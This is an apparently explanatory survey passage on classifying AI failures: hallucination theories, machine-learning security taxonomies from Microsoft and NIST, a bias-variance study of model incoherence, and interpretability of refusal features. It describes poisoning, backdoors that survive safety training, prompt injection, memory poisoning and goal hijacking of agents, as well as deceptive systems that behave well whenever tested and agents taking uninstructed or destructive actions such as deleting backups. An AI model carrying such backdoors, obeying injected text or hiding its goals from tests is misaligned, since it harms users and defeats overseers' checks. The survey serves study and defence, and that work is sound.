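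The example also shows that the reward for guessing can be very small, at half a point in 1,000 for birthdays. If the questions had four options, 200 blind guesses would earn 50 points, a much stronger incentive. Kalai and colleagues prove that the scoring rewards guessing, but their evidence that this matters is the survey of benchmarks. They did not train a model under both rules. For an obscure birthday, raters who like confident answers might well have had more influence than benchmark scoring.

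### Several origins for one label

Users would call all of the following errors hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues trace them to different origins:

| Origin | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The fact follows no pattern and is missing from the training text | The birthday of an obscure person | Let the model look it up |
| The model is badly suited to the task | DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one | Use a model that spells the word out first |
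| The training text contains falsehoods | A common misconception | Correct the text, or train the model further |
| Scoring rewards guesses | An exact date where "I don't know" would be honest | Penalise wrong answers |

The counting error differs from the birthday error. DeepSeek-V3 processes the word in fragments (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that probably had similar training data, wrote out the letters one at a time and counted correctly. Looking the answer up would not have helped DeepSeek-V3, and more reasoning steps would not reveal a birthday that the model had never encountered.

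A single error can have two of these origins. When a model states a wrong birthday, the missing fact explains why it could not give the right date, and the scoring may explain why it gave a date anyway. Fixing either cause could remove the error, so a successful fix does not prove that the other cause was absent. The classes work better as a list of contributing causes than as mutually exclusive categories.

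### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though some writers have concluded from arguments of this kind that it is. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their result covers only models that fit the text well, so it does not apply to this program, which would predict text very poorly.

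Another objection is that a model with a search engine no longer depends on what it has memorised. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but reply that the scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful. This reply works better for their argument about scoring than for their argument about training, because how often a fact appeared in training stops mattering if the model can reliably look it up.

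The division of answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. The theory counts a biography as a single error whether it contains one false date or twenty. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but argue that three categories are still better than two. They also concede that the theory does not cover some errors. For example, if someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake.

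"Next-word training" is too narrow a name for the origin of these failures. Kalai and colleagues say their proof holds for any method of fitting a model to a body of text, not only next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues likewise expect any system that models text to be sensitive to how probable the text is, and any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to how common a task is. Both trace the failures to learning from the frequencies in a large collection of text, so replacing next-word prediction with another way of modelling the same text would probably not remove them.

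### Predictions and later training

Most of the schemes described so far start from failures already observed. McCoy and colleagues instead derived their classes from next-word training before testing models, so the tests could have shown their predictions to be wrong. Their classes can also be described without psychological terms. The "goal" in their method belongs to the training procedure, and they advise against judging models by tests designed for people. They did not run the same tasks on people, who also find probable sentences easier to process, so the experiments do not show that only machines are sensitive to probability in this way.

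The predictions identify which version of a task will be harder, but give no figure for either. Some of them were wrong. For example, GPT-4 counted emojis slightly more accurately than ordinary letters, although emojis are the rarer input. The method also classifies patterns of error more easily than individual errors. To find out whether an improbable answer caused a particular mistake, an investigator would have to repeat the task many times with probable and improbable answers, keeping everything else the same.

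Later training is a larger problem. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues left out the stages after next-word training because they conjectured that the longest stage shapes a model most. The results for o1 show how much a later stage can change. McCoy and colleagues say that reasoning training caused the improvement and next-word training caused the remaining sensitivity, and they count both as support for their approach. Both explanations are plausible, but almost any mixture of improvement and remaining sensitivity would have fitted them equally well. To predict the result, the researchers would have needed a way to weigh the effect of one stage against the other.

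Kalai and colleagues handle this better by making a separate argument for each stage. They reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after next-word training, and much less closely after reinforcement learning. Once a model loses calibration, δ may be large and the guaranteed minimum of errors no longer holds. Depending on what the later training rewarded, a deployed model could then make fewer errors than the minimum for a calibrated model, by abstaining more often, or it could make more.

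## Failure lists from machine-learning security

A model can give a wrong birthday or decode a cipher badly without outside interference. Security researchers also study failures that somebody provokes on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists both kinds. More than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in the previous two years, and the researchers, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted programmers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary for discussing these failures.

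Eleven of the list's 17 entries are intentional failures, caused by an adversary trying to subvert the system. The other six are unintended failures, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They are reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, common corruptions, natural adversarial examples (unaltered inputs that the system gets wrong) and incomplete testing. The definition fits reward hacking well, since the agent does maximise the reward as written, but it doesn't cover a program that misreads a noisy picture, because that answer isn't correct in any sense.

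### What the list records about an attack

For the intentional failures, Siva Kumar and colleagues add three fields:

- **What the attack compromises.** Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can use it.
- **What the attacker has to know.** In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm or has the model's source code.
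- **Whether the attacker breaks the rules of access**, as a burglar or a dishonest employee would.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Compromised | Breaks access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | Integrity | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features used in training | Confidentiality | No |
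| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
| Model stealing | Recreates a model from its answers | Confidentiality | No |
| Reprogramming | Puts a system to a use its makers did not intend | Integrity, availability | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Misleads a system with a real object | Integrity | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
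| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| Backdoor | Supplies a model that misbehaves on a secret cue | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary bug in supporting software | All three | Yes |

Seven of the eleven attacks break no access rule. Someone who submits a doctored picture uses the service as any customer would, so a stronger password would not stop them. This mattered because the developers and lawyers whom Siva Kumar and colleagues consulted tended to think of ordinary break-ins such as data theft. The "yes" entries are less certain. In the paper version of the list, Siva Kumar and colleagues note that the answer for a malicious provider or a backdoor may depend on the contract between supplier and customer.

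Teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners tried out the list, and Microsoft then changed its development process to use it. This is good evidence that people found the vocabulary usable, but it does not show that different people would assign the same case to the same entry, or that products have failed less often since.

### Perturbation, poisoning and backdoors

In a **perturbation attack**, somebody makes a small change to an input so that the system gives the answer they want. For example, noise added to an X-ray can change a program's verdict from normal to abnormal. The altered input is an adversarial example. If f(x) is the system's answer to an input x, an adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

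f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would still give the original answer.

The attack may work because training favours any pattern that predicts the right answer, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture accompanies disease in most of the training X-rays, relying on it raises accuracy. A slight change to the picture can then remove the texture without affecting anything a radiologist looks at. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as a possible explanation for adversarial examples in images.

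Adversarial training, one of the more successful defences, fits the explanation. It adds altered inputs with their correct answers to the training data, so the fragile patterns stop being reliable. It usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, as one would expect if those patterns had carried real information.

In a **poisoning attack**, an attacker contaminates the training so that the trained system behaves differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers inserted malicious records at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by 75% for half the patients.

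Poisoning works because the training procedure fits the examples it receives and cannot independently check them. Suppose a program recommends the average dose of similar patients. With 92 genuine records of 5 mg and eight false ones of 50 mg, it would recommend 8.6 mg, which is 72% too high.

Poisoning can damage all of a system's answers or only a few that the attacker chooses. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect general damage from standard accuracy measures. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against. A medical system that is wrong about one patient in a thousand could still do very well on a test.

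A **backdoor** makes a model misbehave only when a secret cue, called a trigger, is present. In one experiment, a street-sign classifier worked normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign had a special sticker. This is possible because a model can learn a separate rule for rare inputs without getting worse at the others, and developers can measure its performance only on the inputs they have. If none of their 10,000 test pictures contains the sticker, the classifier with the backdoor may score as well as a clean one.

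The 2019 list attributes backdoors to a dishonest supplier who trains the model for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues also include backdoors that an attacker plants through the training data, which are a kind of poisoning. They report that a backdoor in a language model can survive both a customer's further training and additional safety training. The ordinary text used in further training may never include the trigger, in which case the training would not correct the model's response to it.

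### Intent as a sorting criterion

All three weaknesses exist whether or not anybody exploits them, and an accident can expose them too:

| Weakness | An attacker exposes it | An accident exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The system relies on fragile patterns in a picture | Somebody adds noise to an X-ray | A faulty scanner adds noise |
| Training fits false records | Somebody submits eight doses of 50 mg | A clerk types 50 instead of 5 eight times |
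| An irrelevant cue decides the answer | Somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign | A doctor photographs a mole next to a ruler |

The skin-lesion program had learned to associate the ruler with cancer, although nobody had planted that cue. An engineer could treat the ruler and the sticker the same way, by finding the training pictures in which the cue accompanies a wrong or irrelevant label and correcting or rebalancing them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. An investigator with only the model and its data therefore could not always tell which column a case belonged in.

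Real attacks can also be hard to distinguish from accidental corruption. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple alterations such as blurring rather than calculating an optimal change. If the same blur arose by accident, the 2019 list would class it as a common corruption, even if the detector made the same error.

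Sorting failures by intent therefore groups them by what triggered them, not by the fault in the system. Intent still matters for testing, because an attacker looks for the worst input and tries again after a repair, while a faulty scanner does neither. A system that copes well with random noise may still be easy to attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their original tests, including 13 in a single study. Intent also matters to an incident response team, which has to decide whether to block somebody or call the police.

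More recent guidance identifies one class of failure by ruling out that an operator or attacker intended it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Before assigning this class, an investigator has to rule out an attacker, who might have left instructions in a web page that the agent read. Investigators can apply the definition without a theory of the agent's goals, but they need a thorough record of what it read.

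### Failures mixed with their causes

Members of the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, discussed the 2019 list soon after it appeared. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Pai (2019) observed that many entries were failure modes of software components, while others were failures in the process of developing them. Development failures could cause component failures. He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

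Incomplete testing is the clearest example. It is a lapse by developers, and it explains why nobody noticed that a system could not handle fog, so the same incident could count as both incomplete testing and a common corruption. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate incomplete testing with a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which they consider more realistic than an attack on the sign. This case could also count as distribution shift, because a missing sign is a change in conditions.

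The intentional entries have the same problem. If an attacker poisons the training data so that a car ignores stop signs with stickers, the poisoning is the cause, the resulting backdoor in the model is the fault, and the sticker, a physical object, is the trigger. With a list of 17 alternatives, the investigator has to choose one or count the incident several times. A record with separate fields for the cause, fault, trigger and result would hold all of this information.

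The list also omits some failures, such as ChatGPT's caching fault, in which a bug in supporting software compromised confidentiality. The entry for software dependencies covers such bugs only when an attacker exploits them, and none of the entries for unintended failures fits.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Their taxonomy is more consistent as a result, but people can use it only once they know, or assume, that they are dealing with an attack. It describes each attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three attacks compare as follows:

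| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, called "evasion" | Deployment | The inputs |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Part of the training data, and later the inputs |

For systems that generate text or pictures, the taxonomy lists four main attackers' goals: making the system unavailable, making it work wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. One attack can serve several goals, so a count of attacks by goal would include some of them more than once. Prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model overrides its developer's instructions, appears under all four.

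Knowing what an attacker controls helps a developer choose a fix more than knowing the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a medical model to give a wrong diagnosis could poison its training data or alter the X-ray it is given. If the training data is the target, the developer should check where the records came from and restrict who can change them. Those checks wouldn't help against an altered X-ray, but adversarial training might.

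Vassilev and colleagues also identify a fault that underlies many attacks on applications built on language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that the user wanted the model to read can act as a command. This fault fully counts as an origin because it is a property of the system, regardless of who exploits it. It could also cause an accident when nobody intends harm. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email containing the sentence "Please confirm by Friday" might treat that sentence as an instruction and send a confirmation.

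In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and includes a separate index of them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

### Microsoft's lists for AI agents

Microsoft had published its own taxonomy for agents in April 2025, continuing its work on the 2019 list. Its AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's products to find their weaknesses, began with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents. It then refined the taxonomy with colleagues and by interviewing outside practitioners.

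The taxonomy now distinguishes security failures from safety failures by effect instead of intent. A security failure results in a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure often harms users or society, for instance when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. The caching fault would count as a security failure under this definition, even though nobody attacked the system. The change makes cases easier to sort, since an investigator can often observe an effect without knowing anyone's intention. But it also makes the scheme classify failures more by symptom and less by cause, because a bug, an attack and a badly chosen objective can all leak the same data.

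A second division separates novel failures, which people have observed only in agents, from existing ones such as hallucination, which matter more in agents. This division depends on where a failure has been seen so far, not on its origin, so a novel failure would have to be reclassified as existing if somebody saw it in an ordinary chatbot.

Microsoft highlights memory poisoning, in which an agent stores malicious instructions and acts on them later. Unlike data poisoning, it does not change the model's weights. Deleting the stored instructions and checking what the agent may store would be a more direct repair than retraining. Memory poisoning also complicates the fresh-start test, because if an investigator opens a new conversation but leaves the agent's memory in place, the failure will persist and seem to come from the weights.

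In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven classes after a year of testing:

| New class | What happens | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from a third party contains instructions that alter the agent's behaviour | Route of attack |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Result |
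| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims an identity or permissions that another does not check | Missing safeguard |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen carries instructions for the agent | Route of attack |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | Route of attack |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools | Route of attack |
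| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its own construction | Result |

Pai's complaint also applies to Microsoft's list, where a malicious plugin that redirects an agent belongs under supply chain compromise because of how it got in, and under goal hijacking because of what it did. Microsoft added goal hijacking to separate an attacker's objective from the means of achieving it, but put both in the same list. In the goal hijacking entry, Microsoft also assumes that the agent has a "terminal goal" to redirect. An investigator could avoid that assumption by recording which task the user set and which one the agent carried out.

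At least four of the new classes (supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, visual attacks and plugin abuse) involve the fault that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which a model treats data as instructions. Listing them separately is still useful for defence. A company can verify a plugin's source before installing it, but that check won't protect an agent from text on a web page. The four are largely one class, however, when the aim is to explain why agents fail, because they are different routes to the same fault.

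### Predictions after a year of testing

The first version of the agent taxonomy was largely a forecast, based on interviews, analysis of possible threats and early experience. Microsoft reports the year of testing confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed unanticipated failures. The announcement gives no tally and does not identify the disproved predictions.

It does allow a partial check. The first version included failures of human approval, prompt injection through outside content, and memory poisoning, and the testers often encountered all three. It had no meaningful precedent for visual attacks, so the forecast missed those. Without the number of predictions and the result of each, nobody can say whether the list did better than an experienced engineer's guesses.

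Some of the revision came from changes in the products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, spread widely, and researchers and companies published 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025. Agents that operate a screen moved from research into commercial use. A list organised by route of attack will probably need new entries whenever products add new routes, even if the underlying fault stays the same.

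It is also hard to say what would falsify a class, because listing it implies only that such a failure can happen. If a year passes without a case, the failure may be impossible, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Testers who know the list are likely to look for the failures on it, which makes confirmation more likely. Their results show what skilled attackers can make an agent do, but do not measure how often users encounter the failure.

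McCoy and colleagues' prediction about ciphers was easier to test because they named two versions of a task and said which would be harder. Microsoft could do something similar by stating in advance which classes of failure its testers will find most often in which kinds of agent, then publishing the counts.

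## Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting failures by whether a system fails in the same way each time it repeats a task. The researchers wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will mostly fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving so erratically that their actions serve no goal. Sorting failures this way requires repeating a task many times, whereas Microsoft's testers need only one success to show that an attack on an agent works.

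To use the method, an investigator needs the right answer and many attempts at the same task, but not the model's weights or training data. Outsiders can therefore apply it to a company's model.

### Bias and variance

In statistics, bias is the error in a system's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues start from a standard formula,

error = bias² + variance,

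and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all the error comes from inconsistency. For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error.

For a multiple-choice question, one can write the right answer as a list y, with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. This is called one-hot notation. If f is the model's answer in the same notation and f̄ is its average over many attempts, the squared-error version of the formula is

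E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²,

where E means the average over attempts.

If the right answer is A and a model always answers B, then y is (1, 0, 0, 0) and f is always (0, 1, 0, 0), so the error is 1² + 1² = 2. Every answer equals the average answer, so the variance and the incoherence are both 0.

Another model gives the correct answer, A, 90% of the time and B otherwise. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.2. The average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and the incoherence is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9.

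The table adds two models whose wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D:

| Answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong, spread over B, C and D | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% right, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 90% right, otherwise spread over B, C and D | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

For models that are usually right, incoherence depends mostly on how often the model is right and hardly at all on whether its wrong answers agree with one another. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers. A model can therefore have high incoherence even if it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong.

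Statisticians normally apply this old formula by retraining a model several times, with different random seeds or different samples of the data, so the variance measures how much the resulting models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random draw behind each answer and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Suppose ten training runs produce ten models that are asked for an obscure person's birthday. Each model always gives the same wrong date, but the date differs between models. The classical variance is high because the models disagree, but each model's error-incoherence is zero because its answer never changes.

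### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all of them reasoning models from 2025. The tasks needed a definite target, because bias has no meaning without one:

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | The right option |
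| SWE-bench | Fixes faults in real software | Passing all the tests |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about matters such as being disconnected | The option labelled as safe |
| Synthetic task | Imitates a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

The estimates are based on at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, this meant three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. In a check with 100 attempts, the estimates for the whole set of questions stabilized after about 30 attempts, but those for single questions did not necessarily do so. The method is therefore better at describing a collection of failures than at classifying a single failure.

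Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and on SWE-bench with the number of actions it took. This happened in every type of task, although the detailed results for the multiple-choice safety questions cover only the sets with a noticeable trend. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, but on those that needed the most, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, but the largest had only about five million parameters (weights), compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model.

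A more accurate model can be more incoherent. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question, its incoherence is 0. A larger model that answers correctly half the time and otherwise gives that same wrong answer has half the error, but its incoherence is 0.5.

Other studies also disagree about how model size affects consistency. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors was self-consistent. This fits the Qwen3 results on easy questions. But for agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that consistency often worsened with model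 size, even though robustness and safety generally improved.

### Length and difficulty

Models reason longer on harder questions, and their answers to those questions may also vary more from one attempt to the next. Difficulty might therefore explain the link between length and incoherence. More errors alone would not explain it, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of zero.

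Hägele and colleagues controlled for differences in difficulty between questions by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

The control still does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. This would be a property of the question, whichever model answered it. Inconsistency could also lead to longer reasoning, if a model writes more on attempts where it wavers between options.

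Hägele and colleagues also varied the length deliberately by changing the reasoning budget, a setting companies give users to control how much a model may write before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused inconsistency, larger budgets should have increased incoherence. The researchers suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but the companies do not publish how the budgets work. Long reasoning is a useful warning sign of inconsistent errors, but cutting it short might not prevent them.

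### The dispute over danger

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They therefore want relatively more research on reward exploitation and badly specified goals.

The online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about how dangerous the model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent", but this does not show that it would never pursue a harmful goal. A broken program that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the paper emphasised the few settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most settings they were equally or less incoherent.

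Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the measure was meant to be separate from total error. He accepted the point about the broken program. He thought a model with high variance and low bias would still be much safer, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for harmful goals that training had rewarded.

Sohl-Dickstein's answer on size was that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings, the synthetic task and a survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. However, the second group judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is different from the share of its error that comes from variance. The Qwen3 results are more relevant to language models but are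 mixed. His narrower conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence on a fixed task, is better supported.

His argument about safety works if the errors are scattered, but high variance does not guarantee that they are. An agent that maintains a company's computers properly 99% of the time and otherwise deletes the backups would have an incoherence of 0.99, even though every failure is the same harmful act. Over a million runs, it would delete the backups about 10,000 times.

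Rarer acts may not appear in the test. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 30 attempts will miss it 99.7% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that small tests can miss behaviour that emerges once a model handles billions of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced harmful answers to many more requests than a few samples would suggest, even from models that seemed safe.

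The post also criticizes the paper for ignoring deceptive systems, which would behave well until they could safely pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently achieve an unintended outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the test includes occasions when the system pursues its hidden goal, because a system that behaves perfectly whenever it is tested shows no error to divide into bias and variance.

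Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the method cannot reveal a related problem, in which a model's answers drift steadily away from the truth while remaining consistent. Kinne founded a company that works on detecting such drift. However, the drift would appear as bias if the model's answers were compared with correct, up-to-date ones. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where nobody has a list of right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that limit.

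Part of the dispute is about the word "incoherent", which ordinarily describes muddled thought, whereas the measure compares separate attempts. In a comment under the post, a member of the paper's team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The measure does not cover contradictions within one attempt, which *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined among agents that had failed a task. They appeared in 0.43% of the explanations with the fewest words such as "because" and "if", and in 1.89% of those with the most.

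### Signatures, not origins

Consistent and inconsistent errors are best treated as signatures, patterns that narrow down the origin of a failure without identifying it. Neither pattern is defined by its cause, and each can have several causes.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization belongs to the first and a faulty reward to the second, but either can make a model take the same wrong action every time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* names false statements in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning as other possible causes of consistent errors.

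Errors that follow a uniform pattern can have different causes. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent's errors in poker decisions were almost all in one direction. About 38% followed from a poor estimate of its chance of winning, 33% from a decision that did not follow from its own figures and rule, and 29% came in borderline cases. These errors were one-sided across different decisions, not across repeats of the same one, but in either case a consistent pattern does not establish a single cause.

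The same origin can also produce consistent or inconsistent errors, depending on what the tester varies. Mishra and colleagues' models had learned to choose option A. Suppose such a model always does so. If a tester repeats a question with a wrong answer at A, the model makes the same error every time, and its incoherence is 0. If the tester shuffles the options between attempts, the model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time, and its incoherence is 0.5. Switching off random sampling also removes most of the variation between identical attempts, but it does not supply facts missing from the training text.

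Knowing whether a model's errors are consistent does help in choosing a repair. Averaging ten independent answers from the model that is right 90% of the time cuts the variance from 0.18 to 0.018 and the total error from 0.2 to 0.038. Averaging does not help the model that always answers B. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect on variance by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because some actions, such as deleting a database, cannot be repeated and averaged.

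The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to detect. Tan and colleagues tested a method that flags an answer if repeated attempts disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Asking a different model may work better. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A misconception common in web text would probably affect both models, so the small overlap is weak evidence that many of these errors have origins specific to one model. The overlap could also be small because the Llama model is much larger and knew more of the answers.

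The online post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes further tests for inconsistent errors by agents. An agent may lose track of an instruction from early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. An investigator could first repeat the instruction just before the decision. If that prevents the error, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction. The investigator could then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, and if asking prevents the error, the information was probably missing. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but gives no experimental results. Each test would need many repetitions, since an agent that fails one time in ten will usually succeed on the next attempt anyway.

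## Internal mechanisms found behind particular failures

Repeated sampling shows how a model's errors vary, but not which computation produced them. Interpretability researchers look for that computation inside the model. When they find it, they can sort failures by mechanism, grouping errors that the same internal part causes, even if the outputs look nothing alike.

Building such a class takes four steps:

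1. Collect examples of a failure, along with similar cases in which the model behaved well.
2. Find internal parts whose activity differs between the two groups.
3. Strengthen or weaken those parts and see whether the failure appears or disappears. Do the same with randomly chosen parts, because any large disturbance can change a model's output.
4. Group the failures that respond to the same change.

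The third step separates causes of the failure from things that merely accompany it. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can do it only on open models.

### Finding and changing the parts

As a language model processes a word, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used, the list x becomes

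x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in this sum and the number of active features.

Suppose the list is (3, 1, 2), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The list is twice the first direction plus the second, and the third feature is inactive. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

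Researchers *steer* a model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activity while it runs. For example, adding three times the third direction, (0, 1, 1), would turn (3, 1, 2) into (3, 4, 5). The model then continues from the new list.

An attribution graph traces a circuit, which consists of several connected parts. To make these graphs, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an approximate copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replaced some of the original components. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the next word. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity in Haiku itself with "California"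 activity, it answered "Sacramento".

That last step matters because the graph describes the copy and is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their examples show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates.

### Invented facts and the default refusal

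Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models, about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and rarely on the other. In the smallest model, they found one feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Both features help distinguish known from unknown entities across all four types.

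To test whether these features affect behaviour, they asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while removing its direction from the weights greatly reduced them. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, a small Gemma model gave Berlin as the birthplace of the American basketball player Leo Barnhorst. With enough steering towards "unknown", it replied that it had no access to such details.

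The unknown-entity feature seems to work by interfering with recall. Some components of the model normally copy facts about a name to the point where the answer begins, but they draw less on the name when this feature is active.

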